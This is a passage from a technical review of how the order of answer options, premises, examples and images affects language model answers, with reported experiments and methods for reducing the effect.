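The prior is the probability the model gives a letter regardless of the option's content, and the content term is the probability it would give the option without that prior. Suppose there are two options, and the prior is 60% for A and 40% for B. If the content term for the correct option is 55%, the model will choose that option when it is labelled A (0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 against 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18) but not when it is labelled B (0.22 against 0.27). If the content term is 90%, the model will choose the correct option under either letter. With this prior, the order matters only when the larger content term is below 60%.

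Zheng and colleagues used the formula to correct the preference. They estimated the prior by rotating the options on a small share of the questions, for example 5%, then divided the answer probabilities on the remaining questions by that prior.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave a similar explanation: the order changes the answer when a model is undecided between its top two or three choices and also favours certain positions. They tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five benchmarks and found differences of 13 to about 75 points between the best and worst orders. These differences are much larger than any single reordering would give, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best and worst order for each question. On commonsense questions, GPT-4 scored 84.3% in the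 original order, 94.6% in the most helpful orders and 71.7% in the least helpful.

Their evidence for indecision is suggestive. Benchmarks with more errors also had larger differences between orders, and InstructGPT was sensitive to order on over 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was. When they asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models said yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. That figure means little without the rate for questions whose answers stayed the same. The positional preferences again differed between models. With five options, GPT-4 was most likely to pick its first choice over its second when the first choice was A and the second was E, while InstructGPT was most likely to do so when those positions were reversed.

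### Why early text may count for more

Causal attention may still create a general preference for early text, because an early token affects later ones both directly and through all the tokens in between, and each layer adds more of these indirect routes (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*). Training can then strengthen or override this preference.

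Three tokens are enough to see the effect. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's state is one-third each of the first, second and third. In the next layer it averages three states that already contain some of the first token, so the shares become 61%, 28% and 11%. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, token *j*'s share after *t* layers is at most

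*C*(1 − (*j* − 1)*ε*)<sup>*t*</sup>

for every token after the first, where *C* and *ε* are constants between 0 and 1. With enough layers, the first token's share approaches 100%.

Real models don't behave this way, partly because positional encoding, which gives the model information about where tokens are, often makes nearby tokens count for more. Another reason is residual connections, which add each token's previous state back in at every layer and which the proof leaves out. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) include these connections in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* and find that the combined effect often favours both ends of the input over the middle.

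That pattern matches the "lost in the middle" finding of Liu and colleagues, that models use information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* gives the example of a lawyer's AI assistant, which is more likely to find a phrase in a 30-page affidavit if it is on the first or last pages. The article credits Wu and colleagues with discovering the mechanism, but their experiments were less conclusive. They trained small networks to find a matching item among eight, and the pattern appeared only when the training data favoured both the first and last positions. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute more of the pattern to the model's structure.

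A preference for early text could also explain some of Ok and Lee's result, since their better prompt began with the passage, but it can't easily explain all of it. Repeating the options improved accuracy even though the passage still came after the question and the original options. When the passage came first, accuracy fell if the options were blocked from attending to it.

### Premises and worked examples

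The order of the rules in a logic problem also affects how well models solve it, although it doesn't change the conclusion. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave four models rules such as "If A then B" and "If B then C" and asked for a proof, which had to be valid at every step. All four did best when the rules appeared in the order the proof uses them. With 12 rules, GPT-4 Turbo solved 96.5% of problems in that order and 82.0% in an order unrelated to the proof, while PaLM 2-L solved 88.0% and 65.5%.

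Left-to-right reading would explain why models do best when the rules follow the order of the proof, since each rule then comes after the one it depends on. It doesn't explain why the models differed when the order was reversed, with GPT-4 Turbo solving 84.0% of problems and PaLM 2-L only 57.5%. The models also wrote out their proofs, so every step could draw on all the rules. Chen and colleagues mention habits learned from the training data as another possible cause. They found that models tended to apply the rules in the order given and, when the next rule didn't yet apply, often invented a fact to make it fit.

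They also reordered the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems, which lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 94.1% to 85.0%. This drop overstates the effect of a typical reordering, because they searched for orders that made a model fail and used those when they found them.

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives another example of the same order helping some models and hurting others. On some arguments with two premises, GPT-4o models did better when the more specific premise came first, while GPT-4 Turbo models did worse. Order can also affect models that reason at length. In *RiddleBench* (2025), shuffling the clues lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ 32B from 42.5% to 35.8% on family-relationship puzzles and from 17.7% to 14.0% on seating puzzles.

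A newer test found a smaller effect. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, listed up to 1,023 statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 92.6% of the time when they reshuffled the statements, and 96.4% of the time when they sent the identical prompt again. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the figures were 91.1% and 93.7%. Reshuffling changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points. The original and reshuffled orders were both random, so the test doesn't show whether these models still do better when the statements follow the order of the proof.

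A model can also process two orders differently and reach the right answer in both. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models chains of numerical rules in 50 different orders. The more accurate models tended to have internal states that differed more clearly between orders. This is only a correlation, and in the hardest of the three settings it was not statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size. Still, it is a reason not to infer from order-dependent states alone that a model's answers are unstable.

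The order of worked examples can also matter. Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that the best order of the examples in a prompt could beat others by up to 30 points. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether causal attention is responsible. The researchers put ten examples before each question in 20 different orders. They counted how many of the questions that a majority vote over the orders got right were answered wrongly by a model in at least one order.

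On a test that sorts film reviews into five sentiment classes, the share was 45% to 58% for four models with causal attention and 7% to 19% for three models in which every part of the prompt can draw on every other part. On MMLU, it was 18% to 25% for the causal models and 10% to 11% for the others. If the comparison is fair despite the two groups' different training, causal attention accounts for roughly half of the order sensitivity on MMLU.

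## Whether reordering changes more answers than asking again

Many of the order experiments in the previous section ran each question once in each order, so some of the recorded changes might have happened without reordering. To separate the effect of order from chance, a tester needs two sets of requests for every question, one with the order fixed and one with a new order each time. Chance affects both sets, so extra changes in the shuffled set suggest that order matters.

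*Compared to What?* (2026) argues more generally that testers should compare the effect of any prompt change against a reference condition. Its main reference is a harmless paraphrase that alters a similar share of the tokens, which shows whether the change has a larger effect than other harmless edits do. It uses resampling as a further check.

The two sets also have to contain the same number of requests. Suppose a model picks A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, whatever the order. Two requests will produce both answers 18% of the time, while eight will do so 57% of the time. A tester who compared eight shuffled requests with two identical ones would wrongly conclude that order had a large effect.

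Comparing unequal numbers of verdicts can also make reordering seem to change fewer answers than repeating. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 compared pairs of replies and reached the same verdict in both orders 89.4% of the time, but in all three of a set of repeats only 86.8% of the time. The second figure is probably lower because three verdicts had to agree instead of two, not because reordering made the model steadier.

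### Eight requests in one order, eight in different orders

Song and colleagues at Tencent ran this comparison on 20 models, using 1,700 questions with 4 to 32 options each. Of these, 1,200 came from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, and 500 from LEXam, a set of law exam questions. Each model answered every question eight times with the options in their original order. It also answered every question once in each of eight orders: the original, its reverse and six random shuffles. The first original-order request counted in both sets of eight.

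Six of the models were language models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash. All six ran at low reasoning effort, so the results may not hold when the same models reason at length. The other 14 models choose directly among the options they receive. The best known is Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, which returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Song and colleagues tested two versions of Jev and 12 reproductions, which other developers built to behave like Jev.

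Let *y<sub>i,t</sub>* be the option that a model picks for question *i* in presentation *t*, and let *C<sub>t</sub>* be the set of questions it gets right in that presentation. For *N* questions and *T* presentations,

changed-choice rate = (number of questions with at least two different options among *y*<sub>*i*,1</sub>, …, *y<sub>i,T</sub>*) / *N*

retention = |*C*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *C<sub>T</sub>*| / |*C*<sub>1</sub>|.

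GPT-6.1 Sol's results show how the changed-choice rate differs from retention. Reversing the options changed 170 of its answers, which gives a changed-choice rate of 10%. Retention falls only when a right answer becomes wrong, which happened on 56 questions. The model got about 1,215 questions right in the original order, so its retention after two presentations was 1,159/1,215, or 95.4%. Over the six random shuffles, it got another 79 of those questions wrong at least once, which lowered retention to 88.9%.

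Even when GPT-6.1 Sol received the identical prompt eight times, however, it gave the same answer throughout on only 82.0% of the questions.

Other papers use the same terms for slightly different quantities. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) defines accuracy retention as the share of questions a model gets right in every order, divided by its average accuracy. For Jev 1.13 in Song and colleagues' test, both definitions give about 73%. The 2026 paper also defines a pairwise flip rate, the share of pairs of orders that give different answers. Unlike the changed-choice rate, the pairwise rate doesn't automatically rise as a tester adds presentations.

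### A split between two kinds of model

For the six language models, the changed-choice rate was only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points higher with shuffled options than with resampling. For Jev it was about 26 points higher, at 40.9% compared with 15.1% in version 1.13 and 42.3% compared with 16.4% in version 1.14. Jev's average accuracy differed by less than half a point between the two conditions, so testers would have missed this difference if they had looked only at accuracy.

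The loss of initially correct answers, which is 100% minus retention, shows the same split.

| Model | Correct answers lost over eight requests in the same order | Lost over eight different orders |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 9.2% | 27.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 8.8% | 27.8% |
| AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 (the reproduction with the smallest loss) | 0% | 23.2% |
| The other eleven reproductions | 0–1.3% | 30.0–64.2% |
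| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1% | 48.0% |

GLM-5.3-Flash lost far more correct answers than Jev when the options were reordered, but it lost nearly as many when the same prompt was repeated unchanged. A tester who only shuffled the options would have concluded that GLM was more sensitive to order than Jev, even though repetition alone could account for most of GLM's losses.

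The results for the language models support the explanation that chance causes most of the changes, but they don't make individual answers any more trustworthy. An answer that changes when someone resends the same prompt is also unreliable, and 42% of GLM's correct answers failed at least once in eight identical requests.

The results for Jev and its reproductions support the third explanation, that correct answers are not robust. Chance can't explain why a model gives the same answer every time in one order and a different answer in another. The experiment doesn't show whether left-to-right processing causes this. The letters moved with the options, so a preference for certain positions could produce the same result. It also doesn't show that choosing directly makes a model sensitive to order, because the two groups also differ in training, the form of the request and whether they reason.

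The gap between the groups doesn't depend on the number of requests. With three requests in each condition instead of eight, reordering raised Jev's changed-choice rate by 18.5 to 21.7 points, and the language models' by 0.6 to 6.6.

When a model often changes its answers by chance, there is less room for an effect of order to appear. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed its answer on 46.3% of the questions under resampling, and reordering raised this to 51.1%. The extra 4.8 points amount to about 9% of the questions on which its answer had been stable. For Jev 1.13, the extra 25.8 points amount to about 30% of such questions, so the gap between the two models is still large on this measure. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports the same problem in tests of how rewording affects judge models, where inconsistent repeats pull the measured effect of wording towards zero.

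### Repeatable answers to nearly tied questions

Part of the split may come from always taking the most probable option, as temperature 0 does, which exaggerates small effects of order. Suppose the correct one of two options has a probability of 55% in one order and 45% in the other. If a model samples its answers, two answers will differ 49.5% of the time when the order stays the same and 50.5% of the time when it changes. If it always takes the more probable option, repeating the same order will never change the answer, and switching the order always will.

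Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured the trade-off between random variation and dependence on order by lowering the temperature. They had Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 pairs of answers, using 48 wordings of the instructions and both orders of each pair. Two replies to the same prompt disagreed 35.4% of the time at temperature 1 and 0.6% of the time at temperature 0. Over the same drop in temperature, disagreement due to order rose from 5.5 to 17.8 percentage points. For a second judge, Gemma4-31B-IT, it rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 points. Lowering the temperature can therefore turn random variation into dependence on order, but the size of the effect varies by model.

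The twelve reproductions always took the option with the highest probability, so small shifts between nearly tied options may explain many of their changed answers. Jev's behaviour also fits this explanation. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) found that Jev favoured the first option only when its confidence was low. On computer security questions where no option had a probability of 50%, it chose the first option 42.5% of the time, although that option was correct only 21.8% of the time. The preference disappeared where it gave one option a probability of at least 90%.

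Comparing the probabilities themselves avoids the problem of near ties. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) measured how much of Jev's probability moved between options. On TREC, a task that sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for, an average of 16.8% moved when the options were reordered and 4.2% when the identical request was repeated. On CLINC150, which sorts customer requests by purpose, the figures were 6.2% and 1.7%. Reordering moved about four times as much probability as repeating the request, so order itself affected Jev's probabilities. Each task had only 30 examples, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

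### Easy questions, hard questions and lucky guesses

Retention is hard to compare across models because they start with different sets of correct answers. If a model gets only easy questions right, its correct answers are less likely to change than those of a model that also gets some hard ones right. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 487 questions that both versions of Jev and all six language models answered correctly in the original order.

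| Model | Retention over eight orders on the 487 shared questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% |
| Jev 1.13 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.8% |
| Jev 1.14 | 84.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.6% |

On questions that every model could answer, the best models' correct answers were very stable. This limits the claim that a correct answer tells us little about how the model will answer the next time it is given the question. Even on these questions, the claim holds for GLM, but it hardly holds for GPT-6.1 Sol.

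On the hard SuperGPQA questions, by contrast, both versions of Jev lost about 54% of their initially correct answers. Some of these must have been lucky guesses. A model that always picks its most probable option will repeat a lucky guess when the order stays the same and lose it when the order changes, so hard questions can make reordering look especially damaging.

Guessing can't explain all of the losses, because they also occurred on questions that Jev usually got right. On 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, where it averaged about 86%, the two versions lost 8.7% and 10.2% of their correct answers when the order changed, compared with 1.1% and 2.7% under resampling. The losses also occurred with short lists of options. On GPQA Diamond, where every question has four options, they were 16.4% and 22.1% with reordering and 4.1% and 7.1% without it. All twelve reproductions gave the same answers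 to every repeated request on both tests, yet when the order changed, even the least affected lost 8.6% of its correct answers on MMLU-Pro and 23.7% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 3.3% on GPQA Diamond.

### Other tests with the same control

Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares confirmed the result for Jev 1.13 with different questions, from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. They asked Jev each question four times unchanged and four times with the options rotated.

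| Subject | Questions with changed answers, same order | Questions with changed answers, rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 9.2% | 37.4% |
| Biology | 2.4% | 10.6% |

About a quarter of the instability seen under rotation was therefore ordinary variation between requests. Accuracy varied by only 0.8 points across the four rotations in computer security and by only 1.3 points in biology.

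The same split between kinds of model appears when models pick the better of two answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent each prompt twice unchanged and once with the answers swapped. The share of verdicts that changed after the swap exceeded the share that changed on resending by at most 6 percentage points for five language models from 2026, and by 8 to 24 points for eight models that choose directly, including 8 for Jev.

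Older language models were much more sensitive to order. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, the remainder was between 21 and 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) had GPT-4o and a Claude model compare medical answers three times in each order. The models gave inconsistent verdicts in about 4% of cases when the order stayed the same, but their majority verdict differed between orders in 17%. The small effect that Song and colleagues found may therefore be specific to recent language models.

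It may also be specific to order. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, applied the same control to rewording, mostly on questions without answer options. They gave four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, up to 150 questions from each of three benchmarks. The models answered seven equivalent wordings of each question five times each, at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, answers to different wordings differed in correctness significantly more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed 6.6% of the time on the same wording and 17.2% of the time across wordings.

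Faghih and colleagues also held the number of attempts equal. When five attempts used different wordings instead of the same one, the share of questions that a model got right every time fell by 0.5 to 11.3 points, and the share it got right at least once rose by 1.1 to 9.7 points. A tester who only resamples will therefore overestimate how reliably these models serve users who phrase things differently, and underestimate what the models can do with a helpful phrasing. The effect was larger than in Song and colleagues' language models, which could be due to the models' age, their lack of extended reasoning, or the difference between rewording and reordering.

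There is little evidence on current models outside examination questions. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), by Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, models chose between a 50% chance of winning 20 units of game money and a certain payment of 5 to 15. The researchers sent each choice 50 times and estimated the payment at which a model would switch from the gamble to the certain amount. Reversing the order of the options did not move this switching point for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its standard deviation between runs was at most 0.034 units. For Claude Opus 5, reversing the order moved it by 0.95 units, about three times its standard deviation of 0.31.

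A likely reason for the difference is that the three stable models picked the option with the higher expected value. That rule gives a clear answer to every choice except a payment of exactly 10, so neither chance nor order could easily change their answers. Opus 5 was more averse to risk and had no comparably clear rule. The test used a single scenario, so it doesn't show how these models would behave where no calculation settles the answer.

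### Voting and unanimous answers

To reduce the effect of order, Song and colleagues asked each question in eight orders and took the most common answer, but this helped only a little. Compared with the average single answer, it raised accuracy by about 1 point for Jev, 0.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash. For Jev, voting over eight orders was not clearly more accurate than voting over eight identical requests.

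Voting can't recover a correct answer that the model never gives. On more than half of the law questions where Jev changed its choice, it chose a wrong option in all eight orders.

Averaging the probabilities worked better than voting in Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares's test, since an average keeps the difference between a narrow preference and a strong one. On the computer security questions, a vote over four rotations raised Jev's accuracy from 63.3% to 65.2%, and averaging raised it to 67.1%. Averaging four identical requests gained only 0.5 points, so the improvement came from varying the order, not from the extra requests. In biology, where Jev's answers were already fairly stable, averaging over rotations gained only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

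A stricter precaution is to accept an answer only if it's the same in every order. How much this proves depends on how many orders are tried. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of another model that chooses directly, found that two random orders exposed 77% of the unstable questions with three options but only 48% of those with twelve. Four orders exposed 82% of the unstable twelve-option questions. In Song and colleagues' test, Jev 1.13 made its first error on the eighth presentation for 11 questions, and Jev 1.14 did so for 8.

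Models tend to be wrong more often on questions where their answers change. The base model in *Maya a1* averaged 41.6% accuracy on questions where its answer changed and 78.6% where it didn't. But part of this link is unavoidable, because each question has only one right answer, so a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once. In Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares's computer security test, Jev's error rate was 2.9 times as high on questions where its answer changed as on the others. A simulated model with the same accuracy and consistency, but no preference for any position, had a ratio of 5.4. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning that the model may be wrong, but it isn't evidence that the order caused the error.

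A model can give the same answer in every order and still be wrong. Jev gave the same answer in all eight orders on 58% to 59% of Song and colleagues' questions, and more than a third of those answers were wrong. When it gave the same answer to eight identical requests, that answer was wrong more often, about 45% of the time. Among the language models, 18% to 22% of the answers that stayed the same in all eight orders were wrong.

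Reordering the options rarely changes a model's answer when it strongly favors one of them, whether or not that option is correct. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer in all eight orders on about four-fifths of the questions, and 78.5% of those answers were correct, compared with about 71% of its answers in the original order. On roughly one in six of all the questions, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

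## Whether written reasoning, training or redesign removes the effects

For the recent language models that Song and colleagues tested, reordering the options changed few answers beyond those that would have changed anyway. Older models were much more sensitive, so the problem may be fading. But the recent models also reasoned before they answered, and users can often turn reasoning down or off. The effects are a temporary defect if they disappear once a model reasons, is trained on varied prompts or processes lists without regard to order. Otherwise, they show something more lasting about how language models arrive at answers.

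### Restating the question before answering

Reasoning models often begin by restating the question. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, trained a small classifier to detect this from the question and the first 32 words of the reasoning. Three open models restated the question in 71% to 86% of their replies to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This fits Leviathan and colleagues' explanation that repeating prompts helped so little once models reasoned because a restatement acts much like a second copy.

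One of the three, a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model, solved 63.8% of the problems when it restated the question and 57.2% when it didn't. The gap is barely larger than its margin of error, and the model may restate easy problems more often.

In a stronger test, Hao and colleagues took wrong solutions, cut the reasoning off halfway and let the model continue, either directly or after the inserted words "now I need to look back at the question again:". The table shows the share of these failed problems that each model then solved.

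| Model | Continued directly | Continued after the inserted words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (no reasoning training) | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The inserted words helped both reasoning models recover from a bad start. The test used only failed solutions, so it can't show how many correct ones the same words would have turned wrong. Any other nudge to reconsider might also have helped. A separate comparison partly addresses that objection, because a reminder followed by the full question worked better than filler words such as "So" and "Hmm" on two sets of harder problems.

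Hao and colleagues also trained models on two nearly identical sets of worked solutions, one with an opening restatement and one without. With the restatements, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 94.2% of GSM8K instead of 90.8%, and 58.8% of another mathematics test instead of 47.0%. The small Llama model did not benefit on GSM8K, scoring 78.2% with restatements and 80.5% without under a strict grader, and 79.7% and 79.5% under a lenient one. The solutions with restatements were also longer, averaging 175 tokens instead of 136, so extra processing may account for some of the gains.

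Reasoning reduces the benefit of repeating a prompt, but by less than the raw figures suggest. In *Replay Before You Reply*, repeating a text prompt gained less than a quarter as many points under default prompts, which allow reasoning, as under direct answering. But the default prompts also left less room for improvement. Without repetition, for example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 39.8% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 95.6% under the default prompt. Repetition removed about 6% of the remaining errors under direct answering and 3% under default prompts, so by that measure reasoning only halved the benefit.

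### Images that come before the question

Reasoning helps less when a prompt contains an image. A vision-language model turns the image into tokens and usually processes them before the question, so their states don't reflect the question. Reasoning adds text after both but can't recompute those states. Placing a second copy of the image after the question lets the model compute new states that take the question into account.

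The results fit this explanation. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B received the image and question twice, its average score rose by 1.3 points with direct answering and 1.4 with default prompts. The newer Qwen3.8-27B gained 2.7 points with reasoning off and 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 points at low, medium and very high reasoning effort. In the main test, the average over 12 benchmarks rose for all 12 models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, although three of the gains were within the margin of error.

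Only part of the gain comes from relating the image to the question. A control used the order image, image, question, question, which has the same number of tokens but prevents the model from using the question when it processes the second image. The alternating order beat this control by only 0.3 to 1.2 points in three models. In one of them, MiniCPM-o 4.5, placing a blank white image between two copies of the question raised scores on reasoning tasks by 1.6 points over repeating the question alone, more than a copy of the real image did. The extra tokens apparently gave the model room for further processing, regardless of what the image showed.

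*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually do worse when the question comes before the image, even though this is a simpler way to give image tokens access to the question. Models got credit for a group of related questions only if they answered every one correctly. On the NaturalBench benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.1% of groups right with the question after the image and 27.0% with the question before it. Four of the five models did worse with the question first, by up to 17.5 points on NaturalBench and 21 points on Winoground, which tests whether models can match captions to pictures. The order made no clear difference for Gemma-3-27B.

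Putting the question before the image shifted the image's states towards concepts in the question. But it also put hundreds of image tokens between the question and the answer. Attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 6.8%, compared with 14.8% when the question came last. When Abhinandan and colleagues blocked all of this attention, accuracy fell by 5.6 points with the question last but didn't fall with the question first, so in the question-first order the answer had not depended on reading the question directly.

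This complicates the left-to-right explanation. The answer position also needed the question nearby, so giving the image tokens more context was not enough. Distance might explain part of Ok and Lee's result, since moving a passage to the end of the prompt also put it between the question and the answer. Their remedy, repeating the options after the passage, would work under either explanation.

Abhinandan and colleagues recovered most of the loss by placing the question both before and after the image. Repeating the image as well beat the better of the two single orders by up to 19 points on Winoground. The models could write at most 16 tokens in these tests, so their results don't show whether reasoning would have closed the gap.

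### Training on several phrasings

Training could make a model less sensitive to prompt changes without changing users' prompts. The simplest method is to train it on several phrasings of each task. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found a weakness in this method. For each example, training computes a gradient, which determines how far and in which direction to adjust each parameter. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings of the same example produced gradients in opposite directions. Standard training averages the gradients, which cancels about a fifth of their total size.

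Sadrieh adapted two methods that others had developed for combining separately trained models. The first, Prompt-TIES, discards very small adjustments, finds the prevailing direction of the rest and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three phrasings produce adjustments of +4, +3 and −2 to a parameter, the ordinary average is about 1.7, while Prompt-TIES gives 3.5. The second, Prompt-DARE, drops adjustments at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

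Sadrieh compared these methods with earlier ones on four models from two families. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the pairing of a phrasing with an example. A phrasing that helped on one example could hurt on another, so no single best prompt can fix the problem. The two new methods nearly halved the variance across phrasings with little loss of accuracy, but only in models where training adjusted all the parameters. Simply mixing phrasings raised accuracy most but didn't reliably make individual results steadier.

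Halving the variance still leaves a model sensitive to phrasing. If a model answers a question correctly in half of its phrasings, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At 0.125, it would still get the question wrong in about one phrasing in seven. Two further methods, which explicitly penalize treating phrasings differently, made models more consistent on the kinds of task used in training but not on other tasks, so such training may not remove sensitivity in general.

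Sadrieh's methods deal with rewording, and other evidence suggests that training does less to reduce the effects of order. Ok and Lee found almost the same gap between passage-first and passage-last prompts before and after instruction training. Training on repeated prompts doesn't teach a model to do without the repetition either. *Replay Before You Reply* compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model after 5,000 steps of further training, one on ordinary prompts and the other with every image and question repeated. On ordinary prompts, they scored 49.01 and 49.00 respectively. On repeated prompts, the model trained with repetition scored 1.25 points higher than the other. It had learned to make better use of repeated input, but its training had taken more than twice as long.

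### Processing a list without regard to its order

Changing how the model processes a list can guarantee what training only encourages. For list items *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>k</sub>* and any reordering *π* of them, an order-invariant model *f* satisfies

*f*(*s*<sub>*π*(1)</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*π*(*k*)</sub>) = *f*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>k</sub>*).

Early versions processed each item separately, without using information from the others. This removed the order but also made it harder for the model to compare the items. PINE, a method from 2024, lets the model use all the other items when processing each one, by treating each in turn as if it came last. It arranges the other items by relevance, with the most relevant closest to the item being processed. It requires no retraining, but it has to work out a new arrangement for every layer and for every token after the list.

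*RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) simplified this by sorting the items once, for example alphabetically, and then rotating that order so that each item has a turn at the end.

| Text the model is processing | Order it assigns to the options |
|---|---|
| "air" | ammonia, table salt, water, air |
| "ammonia" | table salt, water, air, ammonia |
| "table salt" | water, air, ammonia, table salt |
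| "water" | air, ammonia, table salt, water |
| Everything after the list | air, ammonia, table salt, water |

The arrangement doesn't depend on the order the user typed, so neither does the model's computation. This takes a single run, whereas averaging over every order of eight options would take 40,320 runs. RoToR also avoids a flaw in PINE, whose relevance scores are so close together that rounding can make them equal. The original order may then break the tie, so PINE can no longer guarantee that order won't affect the result.

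A model can answer consistently and still be biased. Sorting the options alphabetically before sending them would make an ordinary model just as consistent, but a model that favours the first option would then favour "air" every time. RoToR treats the items more equally while the model processes the list, but everything after the list is still processed with the items in sorted order, so some position bias could remain.

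The guarantee also depends on the items staying exactly the same. If the letters stay in place while the options move, "A. air" becomes "D. air", which is a different item. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't cover rewording. It also doesn't cover variation from sampling. Some lists also have a meaningful order. For example, "none of the above" makes sense only at the end.

For such cases, Yoon and colleagues run both the ordinary and the order-invariant model, add 0.2 to the ordinary model's probability, and take the more confident answer. They report that this preserves the original accuracy on MMLU and makes the model more robust to order. But it requires two runs, and it no longer guarantees the same answer for every order, because the ordinary model's confidence can depend on the order.

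Both methods change the positions and attention inside the model, so people who can only send prompts to a commercial system can't use them. They also use arrangements that the model wasn't trained on, which may reduce accuracy. Yoon and colleagues suggest that RoToR outperformed PINE partly because RoToR rearranges the items far less often. Models designed without the left-to-right restriction, such as Flan-T5 and Dream in Ok and Lee's tests, avoid this mismatch with training, but they lack RoToR's guarantee.

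### Larger models and more reasoning

On some tests, shuffling the answer options now rarely changes whether a strong model answers correctly. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past LSATs, the American law school admission test, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. Shuffling turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on 5 questions for GPT-5, 7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 for Claude Opus 4. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning changed in this way on 308 and 259 questions.

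Chance could account for nearly all of these changes. GPT-5 gave the same answer to five identical requests on 92.8% of the questions. On the other 7.2%, at least four of the ten possible pairs of answers differed, so two identical requests disagreed on at least 2.9% of questions on average, compared with the 0.5% that changed after shuffling. GPT-5's accuracy was also slightly lower in the repeated runs, so the conditions may not have been quite the same. The small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% and 45% of the questions.

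The small models' answers changed even though they wrote out their reasoning in full, so reasoning alone doesn't make answers stable. The strong models scored about 98% or more, which left few uncertain answers that reordering could change, and their training data may have included these older papers. Ku also turned reasoning off for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their accuracy to about 95%, but didn't shuffle the options then, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their stability came from reasoning.

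*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives broader evidence that size helps. The researchers measured how much small formatting changes altered the influence of words and word combinations on the output of 50 open models. Within a model series, larger models were less sensitive to these changes. Instruction training and including even one worked example in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. The least sensitive model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, still scored 1.27 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (maximum change).

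Larger models weren't consistently more stable when judging images or video. In *Replay Before You Reply*, putting the question before the image lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 6.3 points at 3 billion parameters and by 2.3 at 72 billion, but Gemma 3's loss grew from 2.5 points at 4 billion to 4.2 at 27 billion.

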